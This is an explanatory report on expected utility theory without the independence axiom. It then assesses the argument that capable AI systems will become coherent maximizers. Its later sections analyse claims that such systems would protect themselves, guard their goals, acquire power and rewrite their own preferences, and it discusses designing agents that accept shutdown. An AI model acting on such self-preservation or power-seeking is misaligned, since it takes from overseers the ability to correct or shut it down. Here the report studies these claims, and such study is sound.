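# Which representation theorems survive without the independence axiom, and what this means for artificial agents

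## What the independence axiom says and what remains without it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, or does choose, when it is uncertain what its choices will bring about. The dominant theory, expected utility theory, assigns a utility to every possible outcome and ranks options by their probability-weighted average utility. The derivation of this rule from simpler conditions on preference depends mainly on the independence axiom. Roughly, it requires that a preference between two gambles not change when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. Economists and philosophers have argued over the axiom since the 1950s, and arguments that capable AI systems will become expected-utility maximizers also rely on it. This report covers how much of the theory holds without the axiom and what kind of agent the remaining conditions describe.

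Expected utility relaxed an earlier, stricter rule. *Choice Under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1990) recounts that Pascal and Fermat, in the 17th century, valued a gamble at its average payoff. In 1728 Nicholas Bernoulli described a game that pays $1 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $2 if on the second, $4 if on the third, and so on. Its average payoff is infinite, yet few people would pay more than a moderate sum to play. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli answered that a gain of $2,000 need not be worth twice a gain of $1,000. To someone with logarithmic utility and $50,000 in wealth, the game is worth about $9. The earlier rule was linear in both payoffs and probabilities. Expected utility keeps only the linearity in probabilities, and dropping the independence axiom means giving that up too.

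### The four axioms

A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. For three outcomes, (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) is a lottery that yields the first with probability 20%, the second with 50% and the third with 30%. Mixing two lotteries means taking a weighted average of their probabilities. For example, 60% of (0.7, 0.3, 0) and 40% of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) make (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). This example comes from *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), a machine-checked proof of the main theorem.

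John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility an axiomatic basis in 1944. The modern version places four conditions on an agent's preferences over lotteries. Each condition is easiest to understand through a case that violates it. The first case below comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), and the other three come from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

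1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be as good as the other. An agent with no view on whether two more literate people are better than two more people who reach sixty breaks it.
2. Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r. A coffee drinker who cannot taste a single extra lump of sugar, and so is indifferent between one lump and two and between two and three, but who prefers three to one, breaks it.
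3. Continuity: if p is better than q and q better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture of them is worse. Someone who likes two candy bars more than one, and one more than sudden death, but who would accept no chance of death, however small, for the second bar, breaks it.
4. Independence: p is at least as good as q exactly when a mixture of p with r is at least as good as the same mixture of q with r, for every r and every positive weight on p and q. Someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, breaks it. The second pair is just the first pair with a one-third chance of nothing mixed into both sides.

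The independence axiom has stronger and weaker versions. The weakest one that Gustafsson considers forbids only reversals of preference. If an agent prefers p to q, and each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third lottery, the agent must not prefer the mixture containing q. This version and the other three axioms together do not imply expected utility. Continuity also has stronger and weaker versions, and Ozbek compares the expected-utility theorems that result from pairing different versions of the two axioms.

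### From the axioms to straight, parallel lines

The theorem, in the compact form that Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, gives it, is an equivalence. Preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when some function U ranks lotteries as the agent does and is linear under mixing:

U(αp + (1−α)q) = αU(p) + (1−α)U(q).

Such a U is the expected utility of the lottery. The agent's preferences determine U except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

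An example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows where the linearity comes from. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. Now take a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability 0.2, Bangkok with 0.4 and Amsterdam with 0.4. By independence, the traveller can replace Bangkok with its equivalent lottery without being better or worse off. Only Cardiff and Amsterdam then remain, and the chance of Cardiff is 0.2 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.5, which is also the original lottery's expected utility. Every lottery over the three cities can be reduced in this way to a chance of Cardiff against Amsterdam, and the traveller wants that chance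 to be as large as possible. Without independence, the swap isn't justified, because Bangkok might be worth more or less depending on what else the lottery contains.

Three outcomes also allow a picture, which economists call the probability triangle. Put the probability of the worst outcome on the horizontal axis and the probability of the best on the vertical axis; the middle outcome takes whatever remains. Each lottery is then a point, and the corner at the origin is the middle outcome for certain. An indifference line joins lotteries that the agent finds equally good. If the utilities from worst to best are u₁, u₂ and u₃, the lines of an expected-utility maximizer all have the slope

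(u₂ − u₁) / (u₃ − u₂).

That expression contains no probabilities, so the lines are straight and parallel, and a single slope determines the agent's preferences over the whole triangle. Steeper lines mean the agent is more risk-averse.

The axiom implies by one argument that indifference curves are straight and by another that they are parallel. Suppose lotteries p and q are equally good. Mixing both with q shows that every point on the segment between them is as good as its ends, so the curve is straight. Mixing both with a lottery r off that line shrinks the segment towards r without turning it, and the ends of the shrunken segment must also be equally good, so the lines are parallel. A theorist could therefore keep the lines straight and let their slopes vary.

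### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that tests parallelism, the first between A and B and the second between C and D. The last column uses utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 1.3 for $5 million.

| Lottery | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | – | 1.00 |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% | 1.02 |
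| C | – | 11% | 89% | 0.11 |
| D | 10% | – | 90% | 0.13 |

With these utilities the agent picks B and D. In experiments the commonest pattern is A and D, and no utilities whatever can produce it. The algebra, which Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, sets out, takes two lines. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. A preference for A over B means

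u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtract 0.89 u(1) from both sides and add 0.89 u(0), and the result is

0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0),

which is a preference for C over D. On the scale of the table, everything hangs on whether $5 million is worth more or less than 1.1. Above 1.1 the agent takes B and D, below it A and C.

To see the conflict with independence, let E be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing. A is then an 11% chance of $1 million plus an 89% chance of $1 million, while B is an 11% chance of E plus the same 89% chance of $1 million. C and D are the same as A and B, except that the 89% chance yields nothing. The two pairs differ only in this shared part, which should not matter under independence.

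In the triangle, the segments from A to B and from C to D both have a slope of 10, and the four points form a parallelogram. The indifference lines for utilities of 0, 1 and 1.3 have a slope of about 3.3, so B lies on a higher line than A, and D lies on a higher line than C. An agent that picks A and D must have lines steeper than 10 near A and flatter than 10 near C. Machina says such lines "fan out".

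### A representation that rules out very little

An agent that picks A and D may still satisfy the other three axioms, and a representation theorem still covers it. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, state the result for lotteries over a bounded range of money, citing Jean-Michel Grandmont's work from 1972. If preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, then some continuous function V assigns a number to every lottery, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher number. Without independence, the theorem needs a stronger form of continuity than the third axiom above. It must cover all lotteries that give nearly the same probabilities to nearly the same sums, not just mixtures of two given lotteries.

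V represents such preferences in the sense that an agent who has them behaves as if it maximized V. But V is unique only up to increasing transformations. Its cube or its exponential ranks every pair of lotteries the same way, so neither the differences between V's values nor their averages are meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how averaging such numbers fails. Utilities of 2 and 4 average 3, while utilities of 0 and 5 average 2.5. If only the order counts, the 5 could be replaced by 10, which would make the second average larger.

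One V that fits the Allais pattern is the expected utility from the table minus the square root of the probability of getting nothing. A scores 1 and B 0.92, because even a 1% chance of nothing lowers the score by 0.1. C scores −0.833 and D −0.819, because adding one percentage point barely increases the penalty when the risk is already 89%. So the agent picks A and D, which is not strange for an agent that hates to lose a certainty. But V could also be a continuous function that peaks when the chance of a million is exactly 60%. An agent that maximized it would give up a sure million for a 60% chance of one, and the theorem covers that agent too. The theorem excludes only cycles, gaps and sudden jumps in the ranking.

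The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* likens independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for two thousand years to derive from his other postulates, until János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky found a consistent geometry without it. The comparison is fair about consistency, since preferences without independence contain no contradiction, but it makes what remains seem more informative than it is. Bolyai replaced the postulate with a specific alternative, that more than one parallel to a line runs through a point outside it, and a rich geometry followed. A bare V comes with no such replacement assumption, and it predicts almost nothing about which gambles an agent will take.

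One approach is to assume that V is smooth. Near any given lottery, a smooth V is nearly linear in the probabilities, so the agent ranks small changes almost as an expected-utility maximizer would, with utilities that vary across the triangle. Machina (1982) took this approach in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, prompted by experiments in which people systematically violated independence. The other approach is to look for axioms weaker than independence that still give V a definite formula. Chew and Epstein (1989) start from a general V and treat expected utility as one restriction on it, which leaves room for weaker restrictions.

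### The same choices in a decision tree

So far every choice has been a single act, made before any uncertainty resolves, but the usual defence of independence involves a sequence of events. Machina illustrates it with a coin flip. Before the flip, the agent must say whether it would want p or q if the coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, the agent gets r whatever it answered. Its answer therefore matters only if the coin lands heads, and then it faces a plain choice between p and q, so it should answer as it would have without the coin. The argument is appealing, but it depends on several assumptions about how preferences over lotteries carry over to choices in sequence. A small decision tree makes these assumptions explicit.

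```
start ─┬─ ticket S (9.9%: $5 million; otherwise nothing)
       └─ play ─┬─ 89%: nothing
                └─ 11%: second choice ─┬─ $1 million for certain


└─ E (10/11: $5 million; 1/11: nothing)
```

An agent that plays and plans to take the million has an 11% chance of $1 million, which is C. If it plans to take E instead, it has an 11% × 10/11 = 10% chance of $5 million, which is D. Treating the two-stage gamble and the one-stage lottery as the same assumes the reduction of compound lotteries, which means that only the final probabilities matter, not the stages that produce them.

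At the start, the agent with the square-root V ranks D first (−0.819), then the ticket S (−0.821), then C (−0.833), so its best plan in the tree is to play and take E. If it reaches the second choice and applies V only to what can still happen, the sure million scores 1 and E scores 0.88, so it prefers the million. Its V is the same, but it no longer faces the 89% risk of nothing, which had made a little extra risk matter less. An expected-utility maximizer never has this problem, because the 89% branch adds the same amount to both plans and so doesn't affect which one it prefers.

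The example distinguishes two properties. Separability holds when the choice at a point in a tree depends only on what can still happen from there. Economists often call this consequentialism, which is unrelated to the ethical doctrine of that name. Dynamic consistency holds when the agent later chooses what its earlier plan prescribed. The agent with the square-root V cannot satisfy separability and also carry out its best plan.

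The outcome depends on how the agent handles the conflict. A naive agent decides afresh at each step without foresight. It plays, intending to take E, but takes the million at the second choice and so gets C, the option it ranked last. A sophisticated agent plans around its own predicted choices. It predicts that it would take the million, so it concludes that it can't get D and buys the ticket S. Only a resolute agent gets D, because it plays and then takes E in keeping with the plan it judged best at the start.

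Lotito explains the same three types with a tree of the same shape from the economist Peter Hammond. A person most wants to try a drug and stop in time, next prefers never to start, and least wants to become an addict. The naive person becomes an addict, the sophisticated one abstains, and the resolute one tries the drug and stops. The conflict arises here because addiction changes what the person wants, whereas in the Allais tree it arises with tastes held fixed.

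Writers disagree about whether the sophisticated agent is dynamically consistent. Lotito says it is, because it carries out every plan it adopts. Etchart-Vincent says it is not, because it doesn't carry out the plan it ranked highest at the start, and she calls its conduct merely "behaviourally" consistent. On either view, the sophisticated agent keeps separability but gets its second-best option, while the resolute agent gets the best one by giving up separability.

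## The argument that capable AI systems will maximize expected utility

An agent that violates independence has to give something up in the Allais tree, however it handles the conflict. People have long used sacrifices of this kind to argue that capable AI systems will maximize expected utility. According to this argument, an AI system whose preferences violated one of the axioms would lose things it values and get nothing in return. A sufficiently capable system would not tolerate such losses, so it would come to maximize expected utility, whatever its original design.

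### The argument and its premises

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the argument in two talks. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) conceded that a system with a messy history need not obey anyone's list of axioms. He thought it stronger to argue that violating the axioms makes a system waste resources. He therefore recast them as protection against "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up space, time, matter or energy with no benefit by the system's own standards. Circular preferences are the simplest case. Someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley will waste fuel driving in circles. Other vulnerabilities concern gambles with known odds, as in roulette, or unknown odds, as in a horse race. Omohundro concluded that a system with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational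 economic agent.

To explain why an AI would remove its vulnerabilities, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, described a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. The bird's ancestors had never encountered bumpers, so evolution had not corrected the flaw. He said that a system that can rewrite itself can look through all the situations it might face and fix its weaknesses in advance, at least where the repair would not take too many resources.

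Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, makes a longer case in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He imagines a hospital administrator with $100 million and a list of ways to spend it, from $100,000 for a dialysis machine that saves three lives to $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one. If the administrator saves as many lives as the budget allows, his choices must fit some consistent price per life, even if he would find it obscene to name one. If they fit no price, he could save more people by moving money around. This example is persuasive, but it doesn't support independence because it involves no risk. To defend that axiom, Yudkowsky uses a version of the Allais choices in which a person pays a penny to switch gambles before a coin toss and another penny to switch back after it. He says that his demonstrations are not proofs,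 and he concludes only that expected utility is the best interim guess at how an advanced machine intelligence would look to us, "at least approximately".

Put together, the argument runs in five steps:

1. An agent that does not act as if it maximized expected utility will, in at least some situations, follow a dominated strategy. Such a strategy leaves the agent worse off than another would in some respect it cares about, and better off in none.
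2. A sufficiently capable AI system will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So a sufficiently capable AI system will act as if it maximized expected utility.
4. For almost any utility function, maximizing it gives a system reason to protect itself, guard its goals and acquire resources.
5. So a sufficiently capable AI system will tend to do these things unless its designers prevent it.

Another defence of independence is aimed at people who already accept the rules of probability, and it doesn't rely on exploitation. Suppose a test for witchcraft has two possible results. If one would be evidence that the accused is a witch, the other must be evidence that she isn't, because the current probability that she is a witch is the average of the probabilities after each result, weighted by the chance of that result. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence, and independence imposes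 a similar rule on preferences. If one piece of news would make an option look better than it does now, and the opposite news would make it look no worse, then the option should look better already. Someone who would rather bet on heads for $10,000 than on tails for $100 should make the same choice when there is a 3% chance that the game is off, since the choice makes no difference in that case.

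The analogy shows why the agent with the square-root V is odd. At the start of the Allais tree, it plans to take the gamble E, even though neither possible piece of news would make it prefer E. If it learns that it has escaped the 89% chance of nothing, it will prefer the sure million, and if it learns that it has not, it will have no choice to make.

For beliefs, the averaging follows from the definition of conditional probability, but for preferences it requires two assumptions: that the agent, once it has the news, ranks its options by what can still happen, and that this later ranking should override the original plan. A resolute agent rejects the second assumption. One reason to accept it is that an agent pursuing a goal such as saving more lives should not care which options it had a minute earlier. That is plausible for goals about how the world turns out, but the dispute is about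 whether an attitude to risk applies to outcomes one at a time or to a plan as a whole.

### What the cited theorems prove

The argument depends mostly on the claim about dominated strategies, which its defenders base on a group of theorems. Each theorem has a premise that plays the same role as the independence axiom.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is an equivalence between a set of axioms and the expected utility formula, and it contains nothing about losses. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's forecast, nevertheless credits it with proving that other agents or the environment can exploit any decision process of a different form. That conclusion requires a further claim, set out in Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, that an agent that breaks an axiom will make patently bad choices in some sequence of decisions. The theorem leaves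 open whether this claim is true. Without independence, the remaining axioms guarantee only the general function V.

**Savage's theorem**, published by Leonard Savage in 1954, derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts whose results depend on the state of the world, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given. In place of independence, Savage assumed the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same results whenever some event does not occur, the preference between them must not depend on what those shared results are. He gave the example of a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that one party would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the other would. The businessman should therefore buy it even without knowing which party will win.

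In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, yet would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The two pairs of bets differ only in what a yellow ball pays, so this pattern violates the sure-thing principle. It also fits no probabilities, because the first preference requires black to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. An agent that drops the principle may therefore lose its probabilities along with expected utility, but it doesn't have to. In 1992 Mark Machina and David Schmeidler published axioms that omit the sure-thing principle and still yield unique probabilities. An agent that satisfies them uses these probabilities to turn every act into a lottery, then ranks the lotteries by some function V.

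The **Bolker–Jeffrey theorem** concerns preferences between propositions, such as "it will rain tomorrow", instead of gambles that someone could offer. Two of its axioms, averaging and impartiality, together replace independence. Averaging requires that "A or B" rank between A and B when they exclude each other, much as betweenness places a mixture between its parts. Impartiality concerns a test of whether two equally good propositions are also equally probable, in which each is joined by "or" to the same third proposition that is better or worse than they are. If the two combinations are equally good for one such third proposition, they must be equally good for all. Without impartiality, the agent still ranks "A or B" between A and B, but we can no longer infer one consistent set of probabilities from exactly where it ranks.

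**Dutch book arguments** do involve losses. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money however things turn out. In an example of Yudkowsky's, someone sets a price of $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if Q happens, $0.20 for one that pays $1 if both Q and R happen, and $0.70 for one that pays $1 if R happens, with a refund instead if Q doesn't. Given the first and third prices, the ticket on both events should cost 0.6 × 0.7 = $0.42. A bookmaker who buys ten tickets on both events and sells ten of each of the others makes $4 if Q doesn't happen and $1 if it does.

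Dutch book arguments establish that degrees of belief must obey the probability axioms, and a variant covers how an agent should update them. They don't constrain preferences between lotteries. They also assume something close to independence, because the agent must name a price for each bet at which it would be equally happy to buy or sell, and must keep to that price whatever other bets it holds. *On expected utility, part 4* suggests that an agent naming such prices is already acting as an expected-utility maximizer whose utility is linear in money. For an agent without independence, the value of a bet may depend on which other bets it holds. It could like each bet alone but refuse the whole set because the set is certain to lose. The advice not to accept a package that is sure to lose is still sound, but it doesn't determine the price of any single bet.

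Abraham Wald's **complete class theorem** comes closest to what the argument needs, and Yudkowsky calls it the real argument behind his illustrations. It applies to policies, which prescribe an action for everything the agent might observe. One policy dominates another if it does better in some state of the world and worse in none. If there are finitely many states and policies, and the agent can also randomize among the policies, then a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the states.

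For example, suppose policy P yields a utility of 10 in one state and 0 in the other, Q yields 0 and 10, and R yields 4 in both. Neither P nor Q dominates R, but a fair coin toss between them has an expected utility of 5 in each state, which is more than R's 4. No probabilities for the two states make R the best choice, because one state must have a probability of at least 1/2, so either P or Q has an expected utility of at least 5.

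The example assumes independence when it values the coin toss. In each state, the toss offers an even chance of 10 or 0. This counts as better than a sure 4 only because Wald's framework scores gambles by their average utility. An agent that violates independence may prefer the sure 4, in which case nothing in the example dominates R. So the theorem supplies probabilities over states to an agent that already treats known odds as an expected-utility maximizer would. For any other agent, the theorem supports only the rule against choosing a policy when another does better in some state and worse in none.

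### Thornley's charge and the replies

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, reviewed these results and argued that people working on AI safety had for about fifteen years cited theorems that do not exist. The theorems were supposed to show that agents either maximize expected utility or are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The representation theorems do not refer to dominated strategies. Dutch books and Richard Cox's theorem, which writers often add to the list, constrain only beliefs. Wald's theorem does refer to dominance, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

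Commenters under Thornley's post replied that the theorems are real and plainly concern coherence in some sense. One compared his charge to claiming that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because people dispute the assumptions of Arrow's theorem. The same commenter thought that hardly anyone believed the strong claim under attack. A very powerful AI, the commenter noted, could easily satisfy every axiom except in one trivial situation that will never come up, and it would be no less dangerous. Thornley answered that he was targeting a weaker claim, that every agent that fails to maximize expected utility pursues a dominated strategy in at least one situation, and that no theorem shows even this. He is right about this, and the dispute over the word "coherence" doesn't affect it. The point about trivial exceptions is a good one, but it makes the case depend on how capable systems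 will probably behave, which no theorem settles.

Most of Thornley's positive argument concerns completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has a gap in its preferences. Such an agent could apparently lose a dollar by swapping the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, since neither trade gives it something it likes less than what it gives up. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this policy and knows which trades are coming avoids every such loss. The policy never makes it act against a preference, because its gaps leave it free to choose either way.

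The remedy also bears on independence. It makes a choice depend on what the agent could have had earlier, so it gives up separability, as the resolute agent does in the Allais tree. An agent with gaps loses little by dropping completeness if it remembers its past choices, because it gives up nothing it wants when it sticks to its policy. A resolute agent that drops independence, however, needs its plan to override a strict preference. The one with the square-root V, for example, must pass up a sure million that it would prefer if it looked only at what can still happen.

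Gustafsson's arguments that an agent can be led into losses for breaking transitivity, continuity or independence all assume complete preferences, so as they stand they do not apply to an agent with incomplete ones. Thornley also traces Omohundro's argument about gambles with known odds to a 1987 paper by the economist Jerry Green, who assumed every axiom except independence and claimed "only a qualified bolstering" of the case for independence. But Thornley's defence of incomplete preferences does not cover an agent whose preferences are complete and violate independence. Whether such an agent can be exploited depends on how it chooses over time.

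### A requirement of reason or a forecast

Philosophers who use exploitation arguments usually conclude that rationality requires the axioms. The argument about AI needs different premises, because it must show that capable systems will in fact satisfy them. Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Thornley points out that to forecast an AI's behaviour, one must assume that its choices will actually depend only on what it can still reach. Someone could grant that resolute choice is irrational and still expect AI systems to be resolute, if resolute systems perform well or their designers want them.

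Conversely, training or competition might produce systems that satisfy independence even if it is not a requirement of reason. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is sceptical that optimization would weed out systems prone to sure losses. *AI prediction case study 5* grants that violators are exploitable but denies that this alone would drive an AI to become an expected-utility maximizer.

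Even the claim about rationality is disputed. Schwarz thinks that, as it stands, the argument fails to show that violating the axioms leads to bad choices. The decision trees it uses repeat the same outcome at several points. But an outcome has to include everything the agent cares about, which may include the choices that led to it, so some of the trees may describe impossible situations. An agent may also have no real preferences about the strange lotteries in these trees, in which case it violates the axioms without ever choosing badly.

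Designers may want an AI that violates an axiom. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) discusses the shutdown problem, which is how to build a useful agent that lets people switch it off. One of its proposals gives the agent two utilities in strict order, so that the second matters only when options tie on the first. In general, such an agent violates continuity, because no gain in the second utility can make up for even a tiny loss in the first.

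### Which conclusions need independence

If the argument fails, some capable systems may rank gambles by a V that is not an expected utility, but much of the worry about power remains. Tarsney treats power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about and asks how an agent with randomly drawn goals would value it. He assumes expected utility and calls the assumption substantive, but his central proof uses little of it. If one position widens the agent's options in every direction compared with another, it offers the narrower position's best lottery and everything close to that lottery. This includes a lottery that moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Because that lottery is better than anything in the narrower position, the agent will choose the wider one.

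This step requires a stable ranking in which moving probability to a better outcome is always an improvement. The square-root V meets this condition, but the V that peaks when the chance of a million is exactly 60% does not. An agent that maximized the second V would have no use for more power once it could secure that lottery.

Survival works in much the same way. A destroyed agent is left with a single lottery, whereas a surviving one can usually get that lottery by doing nothing, and can get others too. If V is also continuous, the agent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome for a position it strictly prefers, and the formula for V determines how large a risk it will accept. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome for certain, and any lottery by randomizing, so no ranking can put another position above absolute power.

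All this assumes that the agent will carry out the plan it now likes best. Expected-utility maximizers do so automatically. A sophisticated agent without independence may not, and then extra options can hurt it. In the Allais tree it settles for the ticket S, but if someone removed the million from the second choice, it would play and get D. Information can hurt it too. Tarsney reasons that free information never shrinks an agent's options, since the agent can always ignore what it learns. But the sophisticated agent would rather commit to E before learning whether it has escaped the 89% chance of nothing, because once it knows, it will choose the million. A general preference for more options and more knowledge therefore requires either independence or resolute choice.

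Omohundro's prediction that AI systems will protect their utility functions depends on independence even more directly. He argued that an agent can best maximize its utility by continuing to maximize it. This is false for the agent with the square-root V if its later self applies V afresh. The agent would do better, as judged by V at the start, if it rewrote itself to prefer E at the second choice. It has reason to protect its plan, possibly by changing its own preferences.

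Full expected utility also matters for predicting a system's behaviour one situation at a time. An expected-utility maximizer with fixed beliefs and goals makes the same choice at a given point whatever else might have happened, so a tester can learn what it would do there by presenting that situation alone. A resolute agent with the square-root V would take the sure million in such a test but choose the gamble E when the same choice came up as part of a larger plan.

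## The case that violating independence is exploitable

The theorems that defenders of the AI argument cite do not show that an agent loses anything by violating independence. Two other results come closer to showing this. Hammond's *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988) derived the axiom from conditions on how an agent should choose in decision trees. Johan Gustafsson later turned one of Hammond's trees into a money pump, a scheme in which an agent knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free. Both results assume separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. An agent that violates independence can hardly avoid these results if it accepts separability, but it does not have to accept either result if it rejects separability.

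### Hammond's theorem

Hammond starts from behaviour instead of preferences. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, explains the main argument for trees in which every chance event has a known probability. It concerns a rule that specifies which moves are acceptable at each choice point of a tree. The rule may accept several moves at once, but it must accept at least one. Hammond places three conditions on it:

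1. Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every logically possible finite tree whose end points carry consequences from a given set. Hammond argues that a complete theory should handle even entirely hypothetical problems.
2. Consistency: at any choice point, the rule accepts the same moves whether the remaining tree stands alone or forms part of a larger one.
3. Consequentialism: if two trees make the same lotteries available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same lotteries in both. The shape of the tree makes no difference.

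Hammond's "consistency" is the same condition as separability. Economists often use "consequentialism" to mean separability too, but Hammond uses it for a different requirement. He calls consistency "almost tautological" because an agent that has reached a choice point faces only the remaining decision problem. If an earlier resolution still matters to the agent, Hammond would count keeping or breaking it among the consequences.

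Independence follows in four steps. Let p, q and r be lotteries, and suppose the rule accepts only p when the agent chooses between p and q.

1. Place this choice inside a larger tree. With probability α the agent gets to choose between p and q, and otherwise it gets r.
2. By consistency, the rule still accepts only p at the choice point. Acceptable behaviour in the larger tree therefore yields the lottery αp + (1−α)r.
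3. Now let the agent choose outright, before any chance event, between αp + (1−α)r and αq + (1−α)r. This tree makes the same two lotteries available as the larger one.
4. By consequentialism, the rule must accept only αp + (1−α)r here too.

So a preference for p over q carries over to the mixtures. If the rule accepts both p and q, the same steps show that it accepts both mixtures. Together, these cases give the independence axiom in both directions. The probability α has to be positive. Hammond excludes zero-probability branches because the conditions would otherwise force the agent to be indifferent between all lotteries.

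The agent with the square-root V fails at the last step. Let p be the sure million, q the gamble E, r nothing, and α 11%. This agent takes the million over E when that choice stands alone, but takes D over C when it chooses outright between those two mixtures. It must therefore break either consistency or consequentialism. A resolute agent breaks consistency, because it takes E at a point where it would take the million if that choice stood alone. Hammond points out in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* that a naive agent satisfies consistency but usually violates consequentialism. A sophisticated agent also violates consequentialism.

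The three conditions also exclude cycles. Suppose an agent picks p over q, q over r, and r over p. Offered all three at once, it must find at least one acceptable, say p. Now suppose the choice has two stages, and the agent either takes q or goes on to choose between p and r. The same three lotteries are available, so p should still be an acceptable result. But the agent would pick r at the second stage, so it can never end up with p. A similar split produces the same contradiction if the agent accepts q or r instead.

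Completeness comes from the requirement that the rule always accept something, and people dispute how much this shows. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Grilo (2026) posted a plain-language summary of the theorem. Claude Opus 5 wrote the summary and Hammond approved it. Anthony DiGiovanni objected in a comment that the theorem shows only that we can describe an agent's behaviour as if its preferences were complete. Grilo agreed, and added that an agent that cannot compare two options and picks one arbitrarily behaves like an agent that finds them equally good.

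That is true of a single pair of options, but the theorem also restricts choices across pairs. The agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album accepts either of them, and it still accepts either when a dollar is added to the egg. But when it chooses between the egg and the egg with a dollar, it accepts only the egg with a dollar. If accepting both options meant that they were equally good, this pattern would violate transitivity. So the agent can't satisfy all three of Hammond's conditions, however it deliberates.

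### Why continuity is still needed

The three conditions do not yet give expected utility. In Hammond's example, an agent faces three possible consequences. It always maximizes the chance of the best one and considers the chance of the middle one only to break ties. This agent satisfies all three conditions, but no ordinary utilities describe its choices, because with such utilities a large enough gain in the chance of the middle consequence would make up for a small enough loss in the chance of the best.

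Hammond therefore adds a fourth condition, continuity. If a series of trees differ only in their probabilities, and these approach the probabilities of some final tree, then a move that is acceptable throughout the series must also be acceptable in the final tree. The agent in the example violates this condition. Suppose one lottery gives the best consequence with probability 50% and the middle one otherwise, while another gives the best with slightly more than 50% and the worst otherwise. The agent takes the second lottery however slightly its chance of the best consequence exceeds 50%, but takes only the first when both chances are exactly 50%.

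The theorem implies expected utility if continuity is added. Without continuity, Hammond's three conditions are equivalent to the agent having a complete, transitive ranking that satisfies independence, because any such ranking produces behaviour that meets all three. Anyone who doubts independence must therefore doubt at least one of the conditions. The theorem is useful because it replaces an abstract axiom about mixtures with principles about behaviour, which may be easier to judge. In a 2022 version, Hammond derived independence again from the idea of avoiding predictably regrettable consequences.

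### Paying for a gamble that was free

The 1988 theorem does not involve losses, so an agent might choose differently in equivalent decision trees and not mind. Gustafsson adds a fee to show that the agent has something to regret.

In the simplest money pumps, an agent with circular preferences, like Omohundro's driver, pays for each step around the circle. These pumps are not very convincing, because an agent that foresaw the whole series could refuse the first step. Gustafsson therefore requires that the agent know the entire decision tree in advance, so that the exploiter has no secret knowledge.

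Suppose the agent with the square-root V owns D, which gives it an 89% chance of nothing and an 11% chance of E. An exploiter announces that if the agent gets E, he will offer it a sure $1 million in exchange for E. He will drop the plan if the agent pays him $10,000 now.

```
start ─┬─ pay $10,000 ─┬─ 89%: nothing
       │               └─ 11%: E
       │
       └─ pay nothing ─┬─ 89%: nothing
                       └─ 11%: second choice ─┬─ $1 million for certain

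└─ E
```

Let the fee cost the agent 0.01 on its utility scale, whatever prize follows. At the start, V ranks the possible results as follows:

| Plan | Result | V at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Pay nothing, keep E | D | −0.819 |
| Pay $10,000 | D less the fee | −0.829 |
| Pay nothing, take the million | C | −0.833 |

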